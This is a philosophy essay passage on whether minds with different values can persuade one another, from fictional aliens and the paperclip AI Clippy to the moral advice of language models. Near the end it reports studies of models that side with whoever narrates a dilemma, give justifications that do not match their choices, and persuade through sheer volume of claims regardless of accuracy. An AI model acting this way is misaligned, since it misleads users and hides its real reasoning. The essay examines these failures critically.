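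People who believe in universal arguments may object that they meant only rational minds, and that a mind with a saboteur inside doesn't count. Whether this objection works depends on what "rational" means. If it means being consistent and responding to evidence, Caligula seems to qualify. If it also means caring about other people, then of course every rational being will listen to arguments about other people's suffering, but Caligula still might not.

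Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes morality a matter of whim, because arguments about plain facts have the same limitation. Suppose somebody draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule for learning from samples puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7 if it was certain from the start that the barrel held six balls of each colour, since two of the remaining seven would then be red. Neither can persuade the other without relying on some assumption about the barrel, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about what is in it. However, people can check what is in a barrel by emptying it and counting the balls, and they have no such check for right and wrong.

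### The correct size for a heap

Arguments can also work very well within one species and have no effect on another. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a people called the Pebblesorters care most about making heaps of pebbles of the correct size. They can't say what makes a size correct, but they have strong intuitions about it, and over the centuries they seem to make progress. A great leader named Biko proclaimed that a heap of 91 was correct, and his followers built many heaps of that size. Educated people slowly came to feel that this was a mistake, and eventually they scattered all the heaps of 91, including Biko's original.

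The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, which the reader can see but the Pebblesorters can't. A heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13. The Pebblesorters once fought a war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher from the side that favored these heaps showed his own people a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. They reluctantly gave up their heaps, since 19 times 103 is 1,957. His argument worked because both sides already cared about the same thing without knowing what it was.

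A human with a calculator would be a better judge of heaps than the wisest Pebblesorter. She would have epistemic authority about which heaps are correct in the Pebblesorters' sense, and they would do well to defer to her. But she would have no reason to pile up pebbles herself. She could follow every step of their arguments, and even win them, without being moved to do anything. If she begged them to leave their heaps and help a drowning child, they could presumably follow her argument too, but they wouldn't see its relevance to pebbles.

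This may not be a morality at all. Philippa Foot argued in the 1950s that feeling strongly about something isn't enough to make it a moral principle, and that someone who called clasping one's hands three times an hour a good action would need to explain the point of it. If she is right, the host who translates the Pebblesorters' word as "morally right" has mistranslated it. In that case, the human reader and the Pebblesorters don't disagree about ethics, though they could still fight over a quarry.

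### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate his views on metaethics, and its aliens are much harder to dismiss. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human ship and an alien ship meet near an exploded star. The aliens send over an enormous archive, which a computer program translates with a reported confidence of 70 per cent. In their greeting, they say that the humans haven't attacked them and "therefore you eat babies". The crew laugh at first, but stop when they have read more of the archive.

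The aliens have friendship, honour and loyalty to the group. They also produce about a hundred children for each one that can survive, and the adults eat the rest. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest. The crew's psychologist suggests that the aliens' ancestors kept their young together in pens and couldn't feed them all. Groups that culled them did better, so the adults came to punish any parent who hid a child or showed mercy. Their other moral feelings grew out of this one, and their word for "good" literally means eating children. They now have the technology to give birth to only one child at a time, but choose not to use it because they regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

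Davidson's translator would have little trouble with these aliens, because they share most of the crew's beliefs about the world and many of its values. They also use their word for "good" as human beings use "good", to praise, blame and punish. By Horgan and Timmons's standard, then, they and the crew disagree about what is good. The Confessor, the ship's official guardian of sanity, says instead that the aliens are answering a different question from the human one, so the crew should be no less sure of their own morality after meeting them.

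The aliens try hard to persuade the crew that humans should eat their own children. They offer an argument that they think should convince anyone: every species wants to survive, and a species that has hundreds of children and eats most of them will evolve faster and survive longer. One officer points out that humans already select among millions of sperm and hundreds of eggs, which the aliens may not know. Another asks why the aliens don't have thousands of children each and evolve even faster. But as the psychologist says, the aliens were eating their children for millions of years before they had heard of evolution, so refuting the argument wouldn't stop them.

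The aliens also quote human authorities on the virtues of sacrifice and loyalty. This is more promising, because the crew do admire sacrifice. But they admire people who sacrifice themselves, or something that is theirs to give, and the children don't agree to be sacrificed. The crew aren't persuaded, though the Confessor insists that somebody should read the whole message, because the aliens wrote it honestly and with goodwill.

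Nobody seriously tries to persuade the aliens. One officer wonders aloud about trying, and the psychologist warns that success might be a disaster. The aliens have no concept of forgiveness and write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol. If they came to believe they had done something so terrible, they would hunt each other down until none were left.

One moral argument in the story succeeds, but it is between humans. An officer says that the crew can't impose human standards on the aliens, and that perhaps the children want their parents to eat them. The psychologist replies that the children run away. The officer drops that defence at once, because he already thought that what the children wanted mattered and had only been wrong about what it was.

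Yudkowsky made these aliens up to be like this, so the story doesn't prove that such aliens could never listen. Even in the story, they once changed their minds about something important. They used to exterminate whole groups that disagreed with them. They stopped after coming to accept that large numbers of people could make a reasonable mistake, although those who accepted this killed everyone who didn't.

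### Could the aliens say the same about us?

The psychologist's account of how the aliens came to value eating children seems to discredit their belief. They would have it whether or not it was true, so their holding it is no evidence for it. Charles Darwin had a similar thought in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

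An alien psychologist could tell the same sort of story about the crew. Humans have few children and spend years raising each one, so evolution would have made them love their children whether or not children matter. Street turned this into a dilemma for moral realists in 2006. If evolution shaped our values independently of the moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to match it. If evolution led us towards the truth, realists need to explain how, and it is simpler to suppose that our ancestors' values just helped them to have descendants.

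Realists have replied that we can see by thinking about it that suffering is bad, just as we can see mathematical truths that were no use to our ancestors. But the aliens would say that they have thought about it too, which makes it hard to use the *origin* of their morality against them. The hosts would do better to point to the children, who are in agony and begging to live.

In *The Super Happy People*, the crew soon face a moral argument themselves, from a third species that is far more advanced and has abolished pain among its own members. Its spokeswoman argues from values she thinks humans share. Since humans prefer pleasure to pain, truth to lies and peace to violence, she asks why they still put up with pain, embarrassment and unhappy love affairs. Akon, who leads the human crew, answers that her people feel pain when others suffer, so they too must think some pain is worth having.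 She replies that he has misunderstood. Her people have one general capacity to feel what others feel, never bothered to exclude pain from it, and would do so if they had to.

Akon then says that humans have chosen to live as they do. She replies that their children haven't. A child in pain has no philosophy about the value of suffering and only wants it to stop. The crew had said almost exactly this about the Babyeaters' children, so Akon can't reject the principle without weakening his own case. He could still say that a broken finger is very different from being eaten alive, or that children need some pain to learn what is dangerous. But she has given him an argument he has to answer, which the Babyeaters never managed to do.

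In *Three Worlds Decide*, the newcomers propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before they become conscious, and the other two species would start doing the same as compensation. Humans would give up pain, and the newcomers would learn to make art and jokes. The newcomers expect the Babyeaters to refuse and intend to force them. Akon discovers that he could keep the newcomers away from humanity by blowing up a star, but then nobody could reach the Babyeaters' children either. He says he is inclined to accept. He thinks the proposal is fair, but he hasn't come to believe that human life without pain would be better. His reasons are his concern for the children, which he had from the start, what he discovered about the star, and the knowledge that his side would lose a war.

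### An empty planet

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which force plays an even larger part. A human and an AI called Clippy arrive at an empty planet. The human wants to fill it with love, joy and beauty, while Clippy's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Neither is confused about the facts, and no amount of reflection would change the values of either. Both refuse to divide the planet or trade, so they fight.

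Carlsmith uses the case to examine *subjectivism*, broadly the view that what you ought to do ultimately depends on your own values, once you have reflected on them and know the relevant facts. On this view, the human being can truthfully say that joy is good and paperclips aren't, but no standard independent of them both favors her values. Many people feel that this leaves something out. Carlsmith imagines coming across some men beating a homeless man for fun, and telling them to stop. He would feel that he had the authority to demand this, and he would mean more than that he dislikes what they are doing or that they would dislike it themselves if they thought harder.

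Carlsmith doubts that moral realism alone would supply this authority. If it were an objective fact that everyone ought to maximise pleasure, the human being could tell Clippy that it was making a mistake. But being right wouldn't entitle her to give Clippy orders, just as being correct doesn't give Estlund's experts authority over anyone. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules that agents with very different goals would all have reason to adopt, because such rules let each of them pursue its goals without constant war. He admits that this doesn't fully capture what he feels about the beating.

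This case depends largely on the refusal to share the planet, as Carlsmith points out. Suppose that a war would ruin 40 per cent of the planet and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 30 per cent of the planet from fighting and 50 per cent from dividing it equally. This is an excellent argument for Clippy to divide the planet, even if it only wants more paperclips and doesn't care about joy. The argument fails if Clippy expects the human to cheat, or if it is strong enough to win easily. So even an agent with no moral concern can have reason to listen, but it would be listening in order to negotiate, and the terms would depend on who is stronger.

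### Four sorts of argument

These cases suggest that what a speaker's argument relies on matters more than how strange she is. The visitor could tell the hosts a *fact* they didn't know, show that their views are *inconsistent*, reason from a *premise they share*, or reason from a *premise they reject*. How useful each kind of argument is depends partly on what morality is. The table compares realism, subjectivism and Kantian constructivism, which holds that moral truths follow from what any rational agent is committed to. Street also calls herself a constructivist, but she thinks reasons depend on each person's own values, so her view belongs in the last column.

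| The argument relies on | Realism | Kantian constructivism | Subjectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| An inconsistency in the hearer's views | Useful, since they can't all be true | Useful, and may lead to moral conclusions by itself | Useful, but the hearer's values decide what gives way |
| A shared premise | Useful if the premise is true | Useful, and all rational agents share some premises | Useful, but sharing any is a matter of luck |
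| A premise the hearer rejects | Worth examining, since it may be true | Worth examining if rational agency might require it | Useful only if the hearer might accept it on reflection, or for bargaining |

Facts are the easiest thing for very different minds to share, because the listener can often check them. The hosts could check the old man's medicine even if Clippy warned them about it. If they can't check a claim, they need to know whether the speaker has a reason to deceive them, and Clippy would have one whenever lying led to more paperclips.

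Pointing out an inconsistency is riskier, because it shows only that the hearer has to change something, not what to change. When the officer wondered why the Babyeaters didn't have thousands of children, he had found an inconsistency in their argument, but they might have removed it by eating ten times as many children. The hosts could tell the visitor that she has no good reason to kill frail parents and spare frail strangers, but they should first be confident that she would stop killing parents rather than start killing strangers.

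Shared premises are most useful when the argument is about what to do. The visitor's comparison of the nursing to the ploughing works whatever planet she comes from, because she and her hosts agree about the ploughing. But a premise can sound shared when it isn't, as the Babyeaters found when they appealed to sacrifice. It helps to check first whether both sides sort a few examples the same way.

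The remaining arguments start from premises that the hearer rejects, such as the visitor's belief that a life without work is no longer worth protecting. A realist has some reason to reconsider such a premise, because she could be wrong and a stranger may have noticed something that everybody in the village has missed. A subjectivist has less reason, but still some, because she can be wrong about her own values, as the Pebblesorters were for centuries. For example, a host who hears the visitor's premise stated plainly may realise that he has been treating his idle brother as if it were true.

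## Is a machine's moral reasoning worth engaging with?

Suppose the visitor never came, and one of the hosts instead asked a chatbot about her family's arrangements. The chatbot replies that her family would never leave all the ploughing to one son. The visitor made the same comparison in much the same words. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text until it can continue any passage plausibly. They then train it further to give answers that people find helpful. Some philosophers think the host should treat the chatbot's reply very differently from the visitor's remark, because nobody has told her anything.

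### A life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. Zack is a philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. He left no instructions, and Adam, who loves him, can't decide. A friend tells Adam about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam follows its advice and sleeps easily that night.

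Sparrow compares Adam with two other men. Brian struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost him. Charles's car is making a funny noise, and he does what a reliable garage recommends without further thought. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they chose sensibly. Sparrow thinks Adam is shallow, and that any remorse he later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's.

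Sparrow concludes that a moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it. Anyone good at arithmetic could do Brian's calculation for him, but nobody else can make Adam's decision for him. Sparrow thinks Adam can still get it wrong, and that thinking sentimentally or meanly about his father would itself be a way of getting it wrong.

Sparrow also agrees with the philosopher Raimond Gaita that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Some people can "stand behind" what they say about grief or betrayal because of the lives they have led and the seriousness that others can see in their faces and hear in their voices. The same words can be empty when someone else says them, just as a sentence that is profound when a very good person says it can be banal on a tea towel. Because a machine has no such life, Sparrow thinks that it can't have this kind of moral authority and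 that people couldn't even tell a wise machine from a foolish one.

Adam's story gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because Adam does two questionable things: he asks a machine, and he stops thinking. If he had telephoned a panel of human ethicists, written down their verdict and thought no more about it, he would seem just as shallow. Suppose instead that the app had asked him whether his father put his family first out of weakness or because he never quite believed his own theory, and that Adam had lain awake wondering. He would then be taking the decision seriously, even though the question came from a machine. So the story mostly illustrates a problem with moral deference, which also arises when the adviser is human.

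Sparrow allows that machines could help. He accepts that people may seek moral advice and that much of it concerns plain facts, such as how well Zack would recover. He also says that anyone can deliver theoretical advice, since "its value is independent of its source". A machine, like a book, can explain virtue ethics, which might help Adam see his situation differently. But Sparrow thinks such advice often fails to move people, and that the most valuable advice comes from somebody who has faced a similar choice.

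He is probably right about that, though partly because such a person can also speak from experience. A woman who once asked doctors to stop treating her own father can tell Adam how she felt a year later. If a chatbot wrote that it had been through the same thing, Adam should give the claim no weight. The host has better reason to consider the chatbot's remark about ploughing, because it doesn't depend on anyone's experience.

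### The testimony gap

In later work, Sparrow extends his doubts from moral advice to everything machines appear to say. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim is an action. Someone who claims that a thing is made of copper commits to defending that claim and accepting what follows from it, such as that the thing conducts electricity. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't know that she ought to leave. She can't really mean what she says because she doesn't grasp it.

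The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Anyone who asserts something takes responsibility for it, so others may ask her for reasons and criticise her if she has none.
2. Only a being that others can hold responsible for its actions can take on this responsibility.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.
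5. So a machine's output is no reason for anyone to believe or do anything, unless a human being takes responsibility for it.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept step 3, though for different reasons. Sparrow and Flenady accept it because they think holding someone responsible makes sense only if that person could feel remorse. People tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences by looking at a person's face and listening to their voice, and nobody would know how to do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this view is controversial, but any other defence of step 3 would support their argument equally well.

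On one view, a machine's outputs are like the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't described anything. People seldom notice that the same is true of machines because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for them already. If the machine turns out to be wrong, the person who vouched for it can only offer the excuse that "the machine said so", rather than a justification.

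Step 2 may demand too much. In ordinary conversation, people take responsibility for a claim by explaining it, answering objections and withdrawing it if they can't. Language models can produce text that does all of this. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a model has nothing to lose by being wrong, can't be ashamed of a careless claim, and may withdraw a true claim as readily as a false one when somebody objects. They say that ChatGPT may "report" that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light or answer for failing to. A driverless car does stop at red lights, so the argument has to depend on the inability to answer for failure, which leads back to step 3.

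Step 5 is also a weaker claim than it seems. Sparrow and Flenady allow that someone may observe a machine for a long time, find it reliable, and form beliefs on that basis, so long as she accepts responsibility for doing so. A machine's output can therefore be evidence, much as a thermometer reading is. But a moral adviser is harder to check than a thermometer. It is hard to tell, for example, whether Gina is a good judge of generosity. There is then little reason to rely on a machine's moral *verdict*, since nobody vouches for it and the machine's record is hard to assess.

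### When the hearer makes the argument her own

An argument the host can check is in a much better position. Suppose she thinks about the ploughing, sees that the same reason applies to the nursing, and tells her brothers that they should take turns at both. She has now asserted the conclusion herself. If one of them asks why, she can explain without mentioning the chatbot, and if he finds a flaw, she has to answer him or give way. That seems to be all the responsibility that Brandom's account of assertion requires.

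Checking an argument is different from vouching for the machine that produced it. An engineer who vouches for a medical program accepts responsibility for its outputs in general, including many she will never see. The host is responsible only for the one argument she checked, even if the chatbot's next ten replies are nonsense.

But she supplies the missing responsibility only for what she has checked. If the reply adds that most people who nurse a parent alone fall ill within five years, she can't confirm this by thinking about ploughing. She needs to consult a doctor or a study, because a language model can produce a false statistic as fluently as a true one. She also has less recourse if the chatbot misleads her, because she can only complain to the company, whereas she could demand an apology from the visitor.

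Sparrow and Flenady might object that there is no argument for her to check, since they think a machine's outputs lack conceptual content altogether. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, have an example that answers this. Rahij often jokes to his colleague Sonja, a biologist, that he has read her new paper and she really messed up the statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises she did make a mistake. In another version, she finds the same mistake after a text-to-speech program in a nearby office produces gibberish that sounds like Rahij's joke from a distance. In both versions, she knows her statistics are wrong because she has checked them, so it doesn't matter whether anybody meant anything by what she heard.

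Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, makes a similar point using Sparrow's example of a tea towel. Someone might read a moral message on a tea towel, suspect that the maker only wanted to sell tea towels, and still conclude after some thought that she should apply the message to her own relationships.

Gogoshin also rewrites the story of Adam to include an AI called Hal, which has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate, has to decide soon, and has considered tossing a coin. He knew his father better than anyone else, and nobody knows Adam as well as Hal, so he asks Hal which decision would best fit his own values and his father's. He knows he will have to live with the result either way. Gogoshin thinks this version doesn't invite the moral criticism that the original does.

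That seems right, but Hal's advice to Adam is a prediction about Adam. He can judge how far to trust it by how often Hal has predicted him correctly, so it is more like Brian's mortgage calculation than moral advice. It doesn't show whether Adam's values are good, and an inquisitor's Hal would advise him to burn the heretic. Gogoshin accepts that Hal can at best help Adam decide in line with his own values, and says that a really helpful adviser would also point out considerations he had missed. Nor could Hal settle the matter by predicting that Zack would refuse further treatment, because the prediction would not count as Zack refusing it.

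### Advisers that tell and advisers that ask

Philosophers and engineers have proposed several kinds of "artificial moral adviser", which differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. An early system, MedEthEx, left very little. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. She rated how strongly each possible response engaged four duties (to respect autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just) and said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that fitted all her answers and applied it to new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say.

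Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call a system an *authority machine* if its designers intend users to take its advice at face value. An *inspiration machine* helps users make up their own minds. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. Similarly, an authority machine might tell a customer to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask her why someone would choose the pizza.

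They worry that authority machines would make people worse at moral thinking, just as relying on satellite navigation can weaken a driver's sense of direction. Even if the advice were always right, a user whose machine broke down would be no better at deciding than before she bought it. They also criticise proposals in which the user enters her own values and the machine works out what they imply, because such a machine never prompts her to question those values. They prefer a "Socratic" adviser that mostly asks questions, an idea the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020.

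An inspiration machine still has to seem worth listening to. If Rahij jokingly asks whether Sonja ran the right statistical tests, she laughs and forgets about it. If Billy, who has extensive training in statistics, asks her the same thing, she goes back and checks. His expertise is a good reason to spend an hour checking, though once she has done so, his reputation gives her little further evidence about whether the tests were right. Similarly, if a chatbot's earlier arguments have proved useful, a person can reasonably spend more time on its new ones without giving its verdicts any weight.

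A machine's design doesn't determine how people use it. Some users will treat "Are you sure you want the steak?" as an order and follow it, while others will argue with every recommendation. Whether chatbots lead people to think for themselves is partly an empirical question.

### Do people weigh the reasons?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Participants considered everyday choices between selfishness and generosity. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

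In the first experiment, 189 people read advice they believed came from either GPT-4o or Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. GPT-4o had written all of it. Those who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers, and the name on the advice made no detectable difference. Yet people rated the philosopher more reliable than GPT-4o, by 58 points to 51 out of 100.

In the second, 490 people first chatted with a program called AdviceAI. The researchers had told it to give half of them useful advice and the other half useless advice that looked useful. For example, the useless version told someone who asked about lazy teammates that the team should hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. People gave the useless version very low ratings. But when both versions then gave sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, the researchers found no sign that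 people were less likely to follow the version that had been useless.

In the third experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, but its reasons varied. It gave some people good reasons, such as what the seller could do with the extra $100. It gave others a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. It gave a third group absurd reasons, saying that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons had no detectably greater effect. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people don't follow a machine blindly, but do defer to it when its advice seems good enough.

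The results are worrying for anyone who hoped that people would treat chatbots as inspiration machines, but the third experiment may exaggerate how little people think about reasons. Everybody already knows what an extra $100 is good for, so the "good" reasons added almost nothing new. Even the bare recommendation included a summary reminding people that the laptop would fetch $300, which is the main reason to sell it online. Some participants may have changed their minds because they thought again about the money. No group answered twice without advice, so it is hard to tell how much people's answers would have changed on a second try anyway. A fairer test would use an argument like the one about ploughing, which points out something people hadn't considered. The experiment also used only selfish advice. Many people may be looking for permission to be selfish, and a recommendation gives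 them that with or without reasons.

Sebastian Krügel and colleagues independently found something similar in 2026. They used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others and a screenshot of advice from the older ChatGPT 3.5. Adding a short justification didn't make the advice more persuasive.

### Highly rated advice

People have also compared AI advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in a weekly column for the *New York Times Magazine*. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two such comparisons. One, by a team at the University of Pennsylvania, used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. University students, experts in ethics and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between its advice and Appiah's. In the other, a 2024 study, 900 people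 recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gives more detail about a pilot study at the same university in the autumn of 2023. The pilot used twenty dilemmas from the column and asked people which advice was more useful. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that people wouldn't simply be choosing between two styles.

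The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that an online rater who reads an answer quickly may have trouble accepting something Appiah has thought about for a long time. He saw no reason to trust the average of such judgements over Appiah's own. This is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4o's advice was more correct. The experts in the Pennsylvania study are harder to dismiss, but they rated how valuable the advice was, and they might well value two answers equally while thinking both were mistaken. These ratings still help someone decide whether a chatbot's reply is worth reading. They suggest that by 2023 experienced readers often found such replies about as helpful as a good newspaper column.

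### Winning people over

More recent models can also out-argue people whose job is to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most, a human or an AI tried to persuade someone by text message of a position on British public policy. The AI models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included semi-finalists and winners of major international debating competitions, who had weeks to prepare and could earn cash prizes. The researchers measured how much further people's views moved on a 100-point scale than the views of others who had chatted about something non-political.

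| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best of over a thousand ordinary people in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI, limited to messages of human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI, without those limits | about 14 |

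In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than people who had talked about something else, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words and a minute and a half per message, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's judgments about whether their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

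These results came from a very different situation from the one in which Landes, Francis and Everett found that reasons made no difference. Four sentences about a laptop tell people little that they didn't know, while a quarter of an hour on public policy can contain dozens of unfamiliar facts. The number of facts may matter because each one persuades a little, or because a long list makes a case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say that they can't separate these explanations with their data.

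A chatbot can be convincing without being right, because a skilled persuader's case looks good whether or not its conclusion is true. The experiment suggests that a reader can take away much of the advantage that comes from volume by asking for one short argument at a time and checking it before asking for the next. Much of the effect also wears off. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' had fallen from about 7 to almost nothing. The fundraising experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving some four and a half months later.

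### Better arguments and better judgement

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether training a model to argue well about ethics also makes it a better judge. The study, done at Google DeepMind with a small version of the company's Gemma-4 model, took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from a given ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and learned to write more like the winners. When it gave a settled opinion about which of two arguments was better, it agreed with human raters almost four times out of five.

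They then tested the trained model on other moral questions.

| How often the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options came in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the way the user framed a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

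The model became firmer and more consistent, and wrote "must" and "should" more often. But it was slightly worse at fables, and as likely as before to take the side of whoever was speaking. So a model's moral arguments can come to sound better, even to human judges, without its judgement improving. This was a small model, and larger ones may do better. The fables are also a limited test of correctness, though people broadly agree about the answers.

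Siding with the narrator would be a serious fault in a model that the host consults about her family. If the youngest daughter describes the nursing to it, she may hear that her brothers are being unfair, while a brother who describes it may hear that he is doing his share. Both would become more confident without learning anything from the other's side. Much of what Mill valued in discussion came from meeting someone who disagreed. The host can partly make up for the missing disagreement by describing the case again as her brother would, or by asking for the best objection to what she has just said.

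*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports another mismatch in tests of 13 models. Psychologists sometimes grade moral reasoning by stages, from avoiding punishment up to acting on general principles. Some of the models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. If a model's stated reasons can fail to match its choices, they may be poor evidence of why it chose as it did. That matters to an engineer who wants to predict the model's behaviour, but much less to the host, who wants to know whether the reasons are good.

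More encouraging evidence comes from MoReBench, a test for which philosophers listed what a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas should contain. Leading models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the items. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this unfair, because the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves things out. When they asked the models for lists too, those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' items on a sample of 100 cases. In a wider comparison of 11 models, considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one.

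This doesn't show that the models weigh considerations well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points with its lists, although its essays covered only 54 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6's essays. Either even very small models know a lot about ethics or it is fairly easy to score well by writing a long list. Another language model also did the marking. A list of overlooked considerations is still useful to the host because she can decide for herself which ones matter, but she would need a much better judge if she wanted to be told what to do.

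### What a developer says about disagreement

Companies that make language models have to decide how to respond if a model raises a moral objection. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document, which it calls Claude's constitution, setting out the values it hopes its Claude models will have. It uses the document in training. Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the document after reflection. It also hopes that if Claude ever sees further in ethics than people do, it will help them to see further through legitimate dialogue and argument. Under the constitution, Claude may object to instructions and refuse to take part in what it judges to be seriously wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist human oversight.

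Anthropic offers to consider Claude's moral arguments without giving Claude's judgements practical authority over anyone else. This position is coherent even if Claude's judgement turns out to be very good, because it would be the expert/boss fallacy to infer from this that Claude should be in charge. Letting Claude refuse to take part in something is also different from letting it decide what others may do, just as a patient can refuse surgery for herself without preventing her surgeon from operating on someone else.

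Under the constitution, Claude is also meant to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage people to reason for themselves, partly because it talks to so many of them. This is close to what Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want from an inspiration machine. If a million people ask the same model about a dilemma and all adopt its answer, their agreement is hardly better evidence for that answer than a single reply, because they all got it from the same source.

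A published document doesn't show how Anthropic actually responds to objections, and the company has a commercial interest in seeming to listen. Because Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the constitution is right. An objection that persisted despite the training would deserve more attention, like the dissent of the woman from the visitor's country. But it could also be an unintended side effect of the training, so Anthropic would still have to examine Claude's reasons.

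### If a machine were a person

The testimony gap argument depends on the claim that machines are not responsible for what they do, and philosophers disagree about whether this could change. Sparrow says that a machine could face moral decisions as people do only if it made sense to think that guilt might ruin its life or that forgiveness might transform it. He thinks the machine would need an expressive face and body and a place in people's daily lives, and he suspects that by then it would be unclear whether it was a machine at all. Gogoshin is more hopeful and suggests that a being might notice what matters morally and act on it without being able to feel remorse.

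Sparrow's requirement about faces seems too strict for personhood in general. People can recognise remorse in letters from someone they have never met, and the aliens in the previous section might have no faces that humans could read. Gaita and Sparrow could answer that readers understand such letters only because they have known people with faces. Even so, the account of a person given at the start doesn't require a face. A language model's fluent explanations don't settle whether it fits that account, since it can learn from human writing how people explain themselves.

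If the host found out that her chatbot was a person, the discovery would matter a great deal to how she ought to behave. She might have wronged it by ignoring it out of prejudice, and she would owe it an answer if it objected to how she was treating it. It could make her a promise, refuse to help her, or give her its word about something, and others could blame it if it lied.

But the discovery wouldn't make the chatbot's moral verdicts any more likely to be right. If it tended to side with whoever was talking, it still would, and she would have the same reasons to be careful about its long lists of facts. The comparison with the ploughing would be just as good as before. She might now owe the chatbot some credit for it, but she wouldn't have to change anything she had told her brothers.
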